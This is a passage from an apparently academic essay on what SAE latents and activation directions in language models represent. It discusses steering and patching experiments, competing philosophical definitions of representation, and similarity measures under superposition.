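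A latent for errors in code shows how triggers and effects can differ more subtly. It was active on division by zero and on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in directions written in English. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the bug.

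The triggers suggest the content "this code contains an error", while these effects suggest "an error message comes next". The two usually go together, but a textbook might print faulty code with no error message after it. Another result favours the first content. When the latent was lowered and the prompt began a new line of code, the model rewrote the code without the bug. Lowering a latent that only predicted error messages would be unlikely to have this effect. Templeton and colleagues caution that the result depended on the details of the prompt.

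### Labelling latents at scale

Researchers usually label the latents in a large dictionary by showing a language model the examples that activate each latent most strongly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) argue that this neglects a latent's effects on the output, and they add two methods based on the output. One applies the output layer directly to the latent's direction and lists the words that the direction would promote. The other amplifies the direction on sample texts and lists the words whose probabilities change most.

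They then test whether each description predicts which texts activate the latent and what happens when someone raises its activation. Descriptions that combined all three methods did best on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and in some cases combining the two gave a new meaning. This supports using both kinds of evidence, but a good combined description can still hide a choice between contents. For the code-error latent, "faulty code, followed by an error message" would predict both the triggers and the effects, but it wouldn't determine whether an activation on faulty code that nobody runs is a mistake.

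In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov measured how often a latent's triggers and effects match. Roughly, they gave a latent a high input score if the words associated with its direction matched the text that activated it, and a high output score if raising it made the model produce those words. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering work two to three times better.

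This result shows that an input-based label is a poor guide to which latents will steer a model, but it doesn't show that most latents have conflicting contents. A direction in an early layer may affect the output only through several later steps, so that raising its activation makes no particular word much more probable. Its output score would then be low even if each later step used it as a sign of exactly what activates it. The effects would be hard to describe in words, but they wouldn't contradict the triggers.

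### Coffee, coffins and pigeons

The best-documented individual cases come from Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt's *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They repeated the bridge experiments on Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used existing SAEs with about 32,000 automatically labelled latents per layer.

Some latents behaved as expected from their labels. One in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee, and it responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues moderately raised its activation, the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee.

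The latent in the study's title, in layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee", but it is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues lowered its activation and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unaltered model went on to write about a coffin, while the altered one used words such as "casket". The switch to "casket" shows that the effect concerned the letters rather than the object. The latent's triggers and effects therefore agree, since both concern "coff", and the label was wrong because the examples behind it included too few coffins.

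Their latent for "references to pigeons and airborne topics" is a better candidate for a real conflict. It is active on "Racing Pigeon". Without intervention, the model completed "An example for a bird is" with "hummingbird", but when they raised the latent's activation, it answered "American Robin" at all three strengths they tried. Another latent's label mentions only tennis, but the model answered "soccer" when they raised that latent a little and "tennis" when they raised it more.

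The study also describes latents that are far more active on the marker that opens every text than anywhere else. One of them is labeled "monetary values and financial information". A list of its strongest activations would contain only the opening marker, but raising its activation makes the model write about money, as the label suggests.

Ronge and colleagues present these as examples chosen to test general claims, so the examples don't show how common such conflicts are. Many of the steering results also come from a single prompt, and a different prompt about birds might have produced a pigeon.

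### Definitions that require both sides

Several philosophers have proposed that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property and has a suitable effect. Harding gives the most detailed proposal in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She considers a network performing a task and divides it at some layer, so that an upstream part produces activation vectors and a downstream part takes them as input. On her account, the activations represent a property *Z* of the input if they meet three criteria, each with a test.

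| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about *Z*. | A probe can predict *Z* from them on new inputs. |
| Use | The network uses this information for the task. | Reducing the information makes the output worse in the expected way. |
| Misrepresentation | An activation vector could, in principle, misrepresent *Z*. | On a failed input, changing the vector to fit the true value of *Z* improves the output in the expected way. |

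The difficulty with testing for use is that nobody knows in advance how the downstream part reads *Z*. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for it. Let *h* be an activation vector, *a*(*h*) the vector after an intervention, and *g* a probe whose output is a probability for each value of *Z*. The intervention counts as an ablation of *Z* only if

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the downstream part. In other words, each of these probes must become less certain. Probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before, which Harding calls the *control* condition. Without it, the output could get worse because the intervention had damaged something else.

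How the output gets worse also matters. Suppose a model completes "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an ablation meant to remove grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the ablation instead makes the model favor "was" over "were" by the same margin, its performance may have suffered, but it still represents the subject as singular.

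To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation vector until the probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the researcher is right, the model should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

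Harding uses the control condition to criticise *iterative null-space projection*, a common way of removing a property from a network's activations. The method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the component of every activation vector that the probe reads, and repeats this with new probes until none succeeds. A non-linear probe may still recover the property. The deletion can also disturb other properties, and Harding points out that it must do so when there are more properties than dimensions.

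In the pentagon, removing property 1 this way deletes direction 1, which sets neuron A to zero. If only property 2 is present, the activation vector changes from (0.309, 0.951) to (0, 0.951). Reader 2 gets 0.904 − 0.309 = 0.595 and still fires, but reader 3 now gets 0.559 − 0.309 = 0.250 and fires as well. Properties 3, 4 and 5 each also make a wrong reader fire when they occur alone. Much of the rise in the loss therefore comes from errors on the other four properties, and a researcher who measured only the total would overestimate how much the network uses property 1.

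Harding's definition only requires an ablation to make the probes less certain, so a smaller change would qualify and do less damage. But a change in the plane can be at right angles to at most one of the five directions, so every intervention alters at least four of the five readings, and the control condition can hold only approximately in superposition.

Harding's test for misrepresentation does succeed on reader 1's false firings. When properties 2 and 5 are present, the activation vector is (0.618, 0). Moving it to (0.3, 0) stops reader 1 from firing and changes no other reader's output, so the network's output improves. This result supports the claim that the vector misrepresented property 1. But the researcher had to choose property 1 as *Z* before running the test. If *Z* were "property 1, or else 2 and 5 together", the original firing would have been correct. She accepts that her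 criteria do little to settle which content a state has.

### Whether misrepresentation belongs in the definition

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state *R* of a system to represent *z*:

- *R* carries information about *z*.
- The system can exploit this information, which means that *R* can guide its behaviour in a way that fits the content. A person who uses a map of Toronto to soak up milk is not exploiting what it shows about the streets.
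- Exploiting the information enables behaviour related to *z* that is robust to small changes in conditions.
- *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions overlap with Harding's first two criteria, but Yetman doesn't tie them to a single task. If someone has a map of Toronto, the map should help explain all their journeys around the city, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

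Yetman also omits Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails, but Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A person who turns right only half of the times the map tells them to will reliably get lost even with an accurate map. A map that is right about the highways and wrong about every other street will still serve a driver who uses only highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes its own tests for beliefs and also omits Harding's criterion, which it finds redundant for that purpose.

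Yetman's examples show that a representation can be inaccurate without causing failure. But Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and she says that it usually, though not always, makes performance worse. The map with the wrong streets supports her, because we can call it wrong only if there is a standard it fails to meet. And a belief that counts as knowledge could still have been false if the facts had been different.

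Omitting the criterion also brings back the disjunction problem. Reader 1's firing carries more information about its exact firing condition than about property 1, and the network's reports depend on that condition just as reliably. Yetman's conditions therefore seem to count Reader 1 as representing its exact firing condition, and it could never be wrong about that.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a simpler definition. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Ronge and colleagues adopt this definition, under which the latent in layer 29 represents "coff".

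Freiesleben uses the effects of removing units to question claims about what single units in vision networks represent. In one study of ResNet, researchers matched units to concepts by comparing where a unit was active in an image with where people had marked the concept. They accepted a match if the overlap was at least 4 per cent of the combined area, and linked as many as 37 units to "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably barely affect how well the network detects aeroplanes, and so doubts that the units represent them. But he doesn't cite an experiment that removed all 37 together. If the remaining units can compensate when one is removed, removing them all could lower performance much more than the single removals suggest.

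The three definitions disagree about some fairly simple cases. The table applies them as originally stated, so "not covered" means that a case fails Yetman's sufficient conditions but may still be a representation.

| Case | Harding | Yetman | Freiesleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit goes silent when a sentence contains a negation, and later layers use the silence. Does it represent negation? | Yes | Yes | No |
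| A unit is active on every input, and removing it ruins all recognition, including that of cats. Does it represent cats? | No | Not covered | Yes |
| Reader 1 fires. Does this represent the exact condition under which it fires? | No | Yes | Yes |
| A direction guides the choice of verb, but only in sentences with one exact wording. Does it represent grammatical number? | Yes, for that task | Not covered | Perhaps, to a small degree |

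Freiesleben could exclude the always-active unit by requiring a unit to be inactive when there is no cat, and could admit the silent unit by treating silence as a kind of activity. These changes would bring the account closer to Harding's information criterion. The disagreement over reader 1 is harder to resolve, because it depends on whether a representation must be able to be wrong.

### How a successful intervention can mislead

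A network may not use a direction even if that direction tracks a property and changing the activation along it has exactly the effect we would expect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), which concerns *activation patching*. In this method, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. In subspace patching, they copy only the component along one or a few chosen directions.

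A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. For an input *x*, the neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals *x*. It does not depend on the first neuron. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third.

We can now patch along the direction *v* = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which mixes the first two neurons equally. With an input of 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 3 they are (3, 0, 3). Copying the component along *v* from the second run into the first gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch works by activating the second neuron, which the network never uses, even though the result seems to show that *v* carries the input to the output.

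Ablation gives the same misleading result. Removing the component along *v* from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. The direction therefore meets both parts of Freiesleben's definition. Harding's test is harder to pass. The third neuron still holds the input after the removal, and a probe could read it there, so the intervention doesn't count as an ablation under that test.

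A consumer-function account also has reason to reject *v*. The gradient for the weight on the dormant neuron is proportional to that neuron's activation, which is always zero, so the weight's effect never led training on these inputs to adjust it. The triggers and effects of *v* agree perfectly, but the effects do not help explain why the network is as it is.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching along one direction changed the predicted name. The patch lost much of its effect when they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights maps to zero, even though that part could not affect the output by itself. They found a similar pattern in the recall of facts, but concluded only that subspace patching needs further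 checks. They also described a case where they thought it had found the right direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some explanations that everyone would want to accept. They attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

The three-neuron network gives this reply some support. Its output depends only on the sum 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron), regardless of which neuron supplies it. Calling the second neuron a separate pathway assumes that individual neurons are the right units, which is doubtful in a distributed code. A neuron may also be inactive on one set of sentences and active on another.

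But we can test *v* without this assumption. In normal use, all the variation along *v* comes from the first neuron. If we change the first neuron from 1 to 3 and leave the others alone, the reading along *v* rises as it normally would for a larger input, but the output stays at 1. The network's normal use of the input therefore doesn't go through *v*, even if the patch works well.

The result of patching also depends on which run supplies the new activations. Harding points out that copying activations from a second input can correct an error only if the network represents that input correctly. If it makes the same mistake on both inputs, the patch will leave the mistake in place, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the property doesn't matter.

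### Priority, two contents or no content

Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to what a feature does than to what it represents. They compare this to approving a drug, which requires good evidence of its effects on patients but not a full account of how it works in the body. Their conclusion seems right for controlling a model, and the results of Arad and colleagues support it. But effects alone can't give a direction a content that could be false. If raising the pigeon latent makes "American Robin" more probable, it does so whether or not the text is about birds, so no activation can count as a mistake under a label that only describes this effect. A label that lists every trigger also leaves no room for error.

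It works better to use the effects to choose among the conditions that the triggers suggest. We can list the conditions that a direction tracks in ordinary text and ask which of them explains why its normal effects lower the loss. For the pigeon latent, that condition may be "the text is about birds". Names of birds, including pigeons and robins, are more likely in such text, and the label was perhaps too narrow. If so, the latent should also be active on text about robins, which a researcher could easily check. This procedure is close to Millikan's theory, including her requirement that the producer be able to detect the condition.

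Some directions may instead have two contents. Like a pushmi-pullyu representation, the latent for code errors could both describe the code as faulty and direct the model to produce an error message. These contents fit together because a fault in the code is a reason to expect an error message. The latent for money doesn't fit this pattern, since the start of a text is no reason to write about money. But it is far more active on the opening marker than on ordinary text, and a later neuron with a large negative bias could respond only to that very strong activity. Weak and strong activity along one direction could then have different consumers, and so different contents. Researchers could test this by removing only the very strong activity and seeing which of the model's predictions get worse.

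The remaining possibility is that a direction has no content at all. This is true of *v* and may be true of some latents, since an SAE can find directions that the model never reads. But failing to find a label isn't enough to show that a direction has no content. Freiesleben argues that networks learn some concepts that people don't use, such as a texture that reliably indicates a sweater but that nobody looks for when identifying one. A latent for such a texture would look meaningless in a list of examples. To distinguish it from a direction like *v*, researchers would have to test whether its variation on ordinary inputs affects the output and lowers the loss on those inputs.

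## What carries the content in a distributed code

Co-variation and consumer-function accounts both assign content to a given state, so we must first decide which states to consider. So far we have mostly considered directions in activation space, but there are other candidates. When properties 2 and 5 are present in the pentagon, the activation vector is (0.618, 0). The table describes this state in terms of each candidate vehicle.

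| Vehicle | What it is | The state when properties 2 and 5 are present |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry of the activation vector | A is at 0.618 and B is at 0 |
| Whole vector | The full list of activations | The point (0.618, 0) |
| Direction | A fixed mixture of neurons | 0.618 along direction 1, 0.191 along 2 and 5, −0.5 along 3 and 4 |
| Cluster | A group of nearby points that different inputs produce | Nearest to the group for property 1, unless the pair is common enough to form its own |
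| Polytope | A region in which the same later neurons fire | The region where only reader 1 fires |
| Subspace | Two or more directions taken together | A point in the plane at angle 0° and length 0.618 |

### What makes a code distributed

In a local code, the vehicles of content are single neurons. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. Some trained networks come close to this. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and then damaged its 16 hidden units one at a time. Damaging units with more local functions caused more severe and specific deficits.

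The same textbook summarises an analysis by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1991 asked what "distributed" should mean. The term often means only that each item uses many units, but if a network gave each of five properties its own pair of neurons, the vehicles would still be easy to find. Van Gelder therefore proposed a stronger condition, that the same resources represent different items. He called such representations *superposed*. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he concludes that a single point in the space of representations stands for many contents at once.

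Superposition in van Gelder's sense comes in degrees. The pentagon's superposition is not quite complete, because neuron B does not help store property 1. His sense is also broader than the one used so far, since it includes the rotated code that Shi and colleagues describe, in which two properties share two neurons without interfering. It also applies to weights as well as activations. *Distributed vs. local representation* notes that one set of weights in a typical feedforward network stores many associations between inputs and outputs.

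### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory is superposed in this way, there are no beliefs. They begin with how we ordinarily think of beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We assume that there is a fact about which belief or beliefs he used.

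They then trained a small network to classify ten true propositions ("Dogs have fur") and six false ones ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases in total. Each proposition was a pattern of 16 ones and zeros, half encoding the animal and half the attribute. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

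Their argument runs as follows.

1. Common sense treats each belief as a separate state with its own content, which can help to cause one conclusion and play no part in another.
2. In the trained network, each weight and bias helps to store many propositions, and the information about each proposition is spread over many weights and biases.
3. So no separate state of the network carries a single proposition, and it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition contributed to an answer.
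4. If networks like this are the right psychological theory of human memory, nothing in us is the kind of state that common sense calls a belief.
5. When a better theory contains nothing that an older theory's entities could be, we should conclude that those entities do not exist, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.
6. So if networks like this are the right theory, there are no beliefs.

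Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional conclusion, which doesn't depend on their network being a good model of memory. To strengthen step 3, they trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues see no other shared property that a theory of weights and units could describe.

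An even smaller memory shows that step 3 does not follow from step 2. Suppose one neuron should output 1 for each of two inputs, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles. Adding the inputs gives the weights (1.4, 0.2), which produce the right outputs, since 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 and 1.12 − 0.12 = 1. Both weights help to store both associations. But we can erase the first association and leave the second intact by subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the weights, which reduces the output for the first input to 0 and keeps the output for the second at 1. We can also tell which association produced a given answer, because each contributes nothing when the other's input is present.

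The sixteen-proposition network is a harder case. The patterns for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active units, and four hidden units allow only four directions at right angles, so any separate states would probably overlap a good deal. But whether a network stores propositions separately depends on how its directions are arranged, and we can't settle that just by noting that every weight contributes to several propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concede that the discovery of a hidden separate code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find one.

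### Whole vectors and clusters

Several critics looked for separate states in the activations. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units produce a particular pattern of activity, which could carry the content. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they see no way to say that one such disposition contributed to an answer and another did not.

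The bridge direction is supposed to represent what the current text is about, so it need not last. Whole activation vectors are too specific for this kind of content. "The bridge is closed" and "the bridge is foggy" produce different vectors, and if each vector is a separate vehicle, we have not yet found anything the two have in common.

Andy Clark replied to the 1990 argument by looking for common states at a more abstract level, grouping a network's activation patterns by similarity. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) develops this into a theory of vehicles. He requires vehicles to abstract from the details of particular weights, reflect how the network performs its task, and be shareable between networks trained on the same task. They should also help explain why a network succeeds on inputs outside its training set.

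Single neurons meet these requirements poorly. Training the same network twice usually gives its neurons different roles, and describing what one neuron responds to often takes a long list joined by "or". Shea proposes that clusters carry the content instead. After training, a hidden layer's activation vectors tend to form clusters. Vectors in the same cluster are close together, so they give the next layer nearly the same input, and it processes them similarly. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted spelling into speech sounds, the hidden layer's vectors separated into vowels and consonants, although the training targets were individual sounds. If a new word's vector falls into an existing cluster, the network processes it as it did the training examples there, which explains how it can get the new word right.

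Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, uses his proposal to argue that such networks do have representations. According to Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a cluster's content on this view is the class with which it is most highly associated. This co-variation rule needs some way to exclude disjunctive contents. But two networks with very different weights can form the same clusters, so the theory does answer the objection that networks storing the same information have nothing in common. The theory does not account for lasting beliefs, because a network occupies a cluster only while processing a suitable input.

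Clusters suit networks that sort each input into one class. In superposition, an input can have several properties at once, and each combination produces a different point. If a layer can hold any ten of 1,000 properties, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, most of which will never occur. Treating each combination as a separate vehicle would also hide what the combinations share.

### Polytopes

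Azhar (2016) draws the boundaries according to what the rest of the network does. In Townsend's summary, the vehicle is a *polytope*, a flat-sided region containing the possible activation patterns that lead to a given output classification. Its content is the class of input with which it has the highest mutual information.

In the pentagon, each reader fires only beyond a straight line 0.309 from the centre. The five lines form a five-pointed star and cut the plane into 16 regions, which are the pentagon's polytopes. No reader fires in the middle of the star, exactly one fires in each of its five points, and two or three neighbouring readers fire in each of the ten regions outside. The 32 patterns of properties can therefore produce at most 16 different responses, which is one reason the readers make mistakes.

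The point of the star where only reader 1 fires contains (0.618, 0), the vector for properties 2 and 5 together. Its tip is (1, 0), the vector for property 1 alone. If polytopes carry the content, these two cases count as the same state, whereas clusters could separate them if properties 2 and 5 often occurred together. Polytopes seem the better choice on a consumer-function account, because no reader responds to the difference.

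But the number of polytopes also grows quickly. Twenty readers of ten neurons can divide activation space into as many as 616,666 polytopes, so we need a way to describe what different polytopes have in common. Reader 1 fires in six of the pentagon's 16 polytopes, and all six have a reading above 0.309 along direction 1. Directions therefore describe the readers' behaviour more concisely than polytopes do.

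### Whether directions answer the 1990 argument

Directions have many of the properties that Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network must lack. The bridge direction, for example, is active on only some inputs, and researchers can test its effects by steering and ablation. So it makes sense to ask whether it contributed to a particular answer, even though it shares its neurons with many other directions.

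In superposition, the vehicles for different properties are only partly separate. Deleting direction 1 from the pentagon, for example, made wrong readers fire for every other property. Common sense may not require more separation than that, since people also find it hard to give up one belief without disturbing others. A harder problem is that different learned dictionaries can find different directions in the same activations.

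Even a perfectly separate bridge direction would have only a topic. It wouldn't carry a proposition that could be true or false, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco", so it wouldn't be a belief. A model that knows this fact must store it in its weights, and the 1990 argument was mainly about what weights store. Some relevant evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed single facts in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by adding to one layer's weights a term that pairs one input direction with one output direction. The same operation erased an association from the two-weight memory above, but here it wrote a new association instead of deleting one.

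The success of these edits suggests that a network can gain one proposition at a time, but not that it originally stored the old fact at the edited location. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers where a fact seemed to be stored were a poor guide to the best layers to edit. Interpretability research has therefore weakened step 3 for what a network is currently processing, but the question remains open for stored propositions.

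### Circles and curves

Some contents need more than one direction. In 2024 Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for properties that language models store in several dimensions, and found that the representations of the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, as do those of the months. A circle needs a two-dimensional *subspace*, which consists of every combination of two directions.

On an ideal circle of the seven days, adjacent days are 51.4 degrees apart. The reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.623 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. Adding a reading along the perpendicular direction identifies every day. The two readings also make arithmetic simple, because moving forward two days is a rotation of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the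 circle by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activations to another day's place on the circle tended to change the answer to match.

Engels and colleagues count a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if, roughly, no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. This test excludes some planes that merely hold two unrelated properties. But the plane of the pentagon, which by construction stores five separate properties, would pass if we treated it as one feature. Its five corners can't all lie on two axes, and no pair of axes gives independent readings.

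Whether a plane is one vehicle or holds several overlapping ones depends on how other components read it, so we can't tell from the shape of the activations. Each reader in the pentagon takes a dot product with one direction, while a component that adds days by rotation has to use both coordinates.

In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks the number of characters written on the current line, and the activations for successive counts trace a curve that bends through several dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width. Each SAE latent the researchers found was active over a limited range of counts, like place cells in a rat's brain, which are active in particular locations.

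A latent labeled "about 40 characters" could be accurately labeled and still be a poor choice of vehicle, because the heads respond to where the count lies along the whole curve, and a list of latents leaves out the order of the counts unless we add it. Bending through several dimensions also lets the curve keep the counts in order and put more distance between neighbours without making the activations very large. Along a straight line, distant counts would be far apart but neighbouring ones would be hard to distinguish. Modell and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically how distance along such a curve could match differences in the property.

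### Content from position

If the order of points on a curve matters, perhaps content comes from position. Paul Churchland has long defended such a view, called *state-space semantics*. According to Townsend, Churchland's early examples gave each neuron's axis a meaning, and a point's content depended on where it lay along each axis. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this makes it impossible to say when two networks represent the same thing. No two brains have the same neurons and connections, and if the axes differ, a position in one space has no counterpart in the other.

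Churchland argued in 1998 that the content of an activation pattern depends only on its position relative to other patterns. In a network that recognises faces, for example, we can average the activation vectors for each person's photographs to get that person's typical point. What this point represents depends on its distances from the other people's typical points. These distances don't depend on how many neurons the network has or what each one does.

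Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) proposed a way to measure how closely two networks' representations agree. They gave both networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and measured the correlation between the two sets of distances. Networks trained to recognise five colours from reflected light grouped the colours in very similar ways.

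Fodor and Lepore denied that such results bear on content. One problem is that the method pairs points in one network with points in the other by their inputs, so it already relies partly on co-variation. In the pentagon, relative position alone cannot distinguish property 1 from property 2, because each corner has two neighbours at one distance and two other corners at a greater distance. Ten ways of matching the corners to the five properties preserve every distance. A less symmetrical arrangement would allow fewer matchings, but something outside the network must still connect it to colours, say, rather than to another set of things with the same pattern of similarities.

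The distances may not always matter to the network. Townsend trained many networks on faces and colours. The colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour similarity. The arrangements of faces sometimes varied between networks, and a network did not always need a consistent one to identify the faces correctly. In those cases, the distances between faces seem to be by-products of training.

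More recent accounts deal with this by requiring a system to use the structure. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets two conditions for a structural correspondence to determine content. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well these relations match the external ones. If colour differences between neurons happened to mirror relations among nearby objects, they would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

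To illustrate causal sensitivity, Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) of how language models name capital cities. When a model was about to answer "Poland", one of its layers added a particular vector and the answer became "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the results suggest that some models use the offset between a country and its capital.

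That offset could match the real relation between countries and capitals, or a pattern in how people use the words. To find out which correspondence the model uses, Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit each one more closely and seeing which change improves performance more. For a model trained only to predict text, performance means success at prediction. The two adjustments can conflict. Writers may mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than they mention Canberra, so bringing the activations closer to geography will sometimes take them further from word use. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of such an experiment. They pushed the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing a pattern in word use.

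### Similarity scores under superposition

Laakso and Cottrell's method is an early form of what neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) warns that no single space is the correct one for comparing patterns of activity, so the results depend partly on the measure. Superposition adds a more specific problem, which Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*.

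Let *z* list the strengths of *n* properties, and let the columns of a matrix *A* be their directions in *m* neurons, so that the activation vector is *y* = *Az*. Two networks, *a* and *b*, store the same properties along different directions. The matrix *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* contains the dot product of every pair of directions in a network. If the properties are uncorrelated and vary equally, and there are enough inputs, two standard similarity scores both approach

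Tr(*G*ₐ*G*_b) / √[ Tr(*G*ₐ²) Tr(*G*_b²) ]

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in *G*ₐ and *G*_b, and the denominator scales the score so that identical matrices get 1. The score therefore compares how the two networks arrange their directions, even when they store the same properties. If each network chooses its directions at random, the expected score is roughly *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. Two such networks that each store the same 1,000 properties in 100 neurons would score about 0.09.

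The pentagon gives an extreme case. Suppose a second network stores the same five properties in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 around the plane, so that neighbours in one network are never neighbours in the other. The five diagonal entries add 5 to the numerator, and the other twenty add 20 × 0.309 × (−0.809) = −5. The score is therefore exactly zero, even though each network has a reader for every property that identifies it correctly when it occurs alone.

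Superposition can reverse the ranking of network pairs by similarity. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs that shared only part of their properties scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the latter packed theirs into fewer neurons. Superposition lowers similarity scores in these cases, whereas the chance agreement that Gröger and colleagues found raises scores as models grow.

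A low score doesn't necessarily mean that information has been lost. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs to compress sparse properties and recover them, then measured how well the properties recovered by one predicted the other's activations. The result stayed near 1 as long as there were enough neurons for recovery, while predictions from the raw activations got worse with more compression. SAE latents also agreed more closely than raw activations in real vision and language models. The true properties in those models are unknown, so the higher agreement is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it.

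These results are a problem for a theory on which distances alone fix content, because it implies that the two pentagons represent different things even though their readers recover the same five properties. Comparing recovered latents gives the more sensible result that the pentagons represent the same things, but it treats directions as the vehicles and ignores their arrangement. Williams's conditions avoid the problem because no reader in either pentagon uses the distances between directions, and the arrangement only serves to fit five properties into two neurons.

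Even when a network does use relations between points, distance may be the wrong relation to measure. Suppose one network places the days around a circle in their usual order, while another uses the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. If all days are equally common, the similarity score for these two circles is again zero. But the second network can also add days by rotation, with 51.4 degrees standing for two days instead of one. In each circle, the same rotation always moves the date forward by the same number of days, and this relation explains success at the task.

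## Interference as error, noise or part of the content

Interference also makes readers fire when their properties are absent, and these firings may not all be mistakes. In the pentagon, properties 2 and 5 together make reader 1 fire but not readers 2 and 5, so the network treats the pair as property 1. We could say that reader 1's firing misrepresents the input. We could also say that the firing means "property 1, or 2 and 5 together" and is therefore correct, or that the activation vector correctly represents the pair and reader 1 misreads it.

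### What a firing is worth

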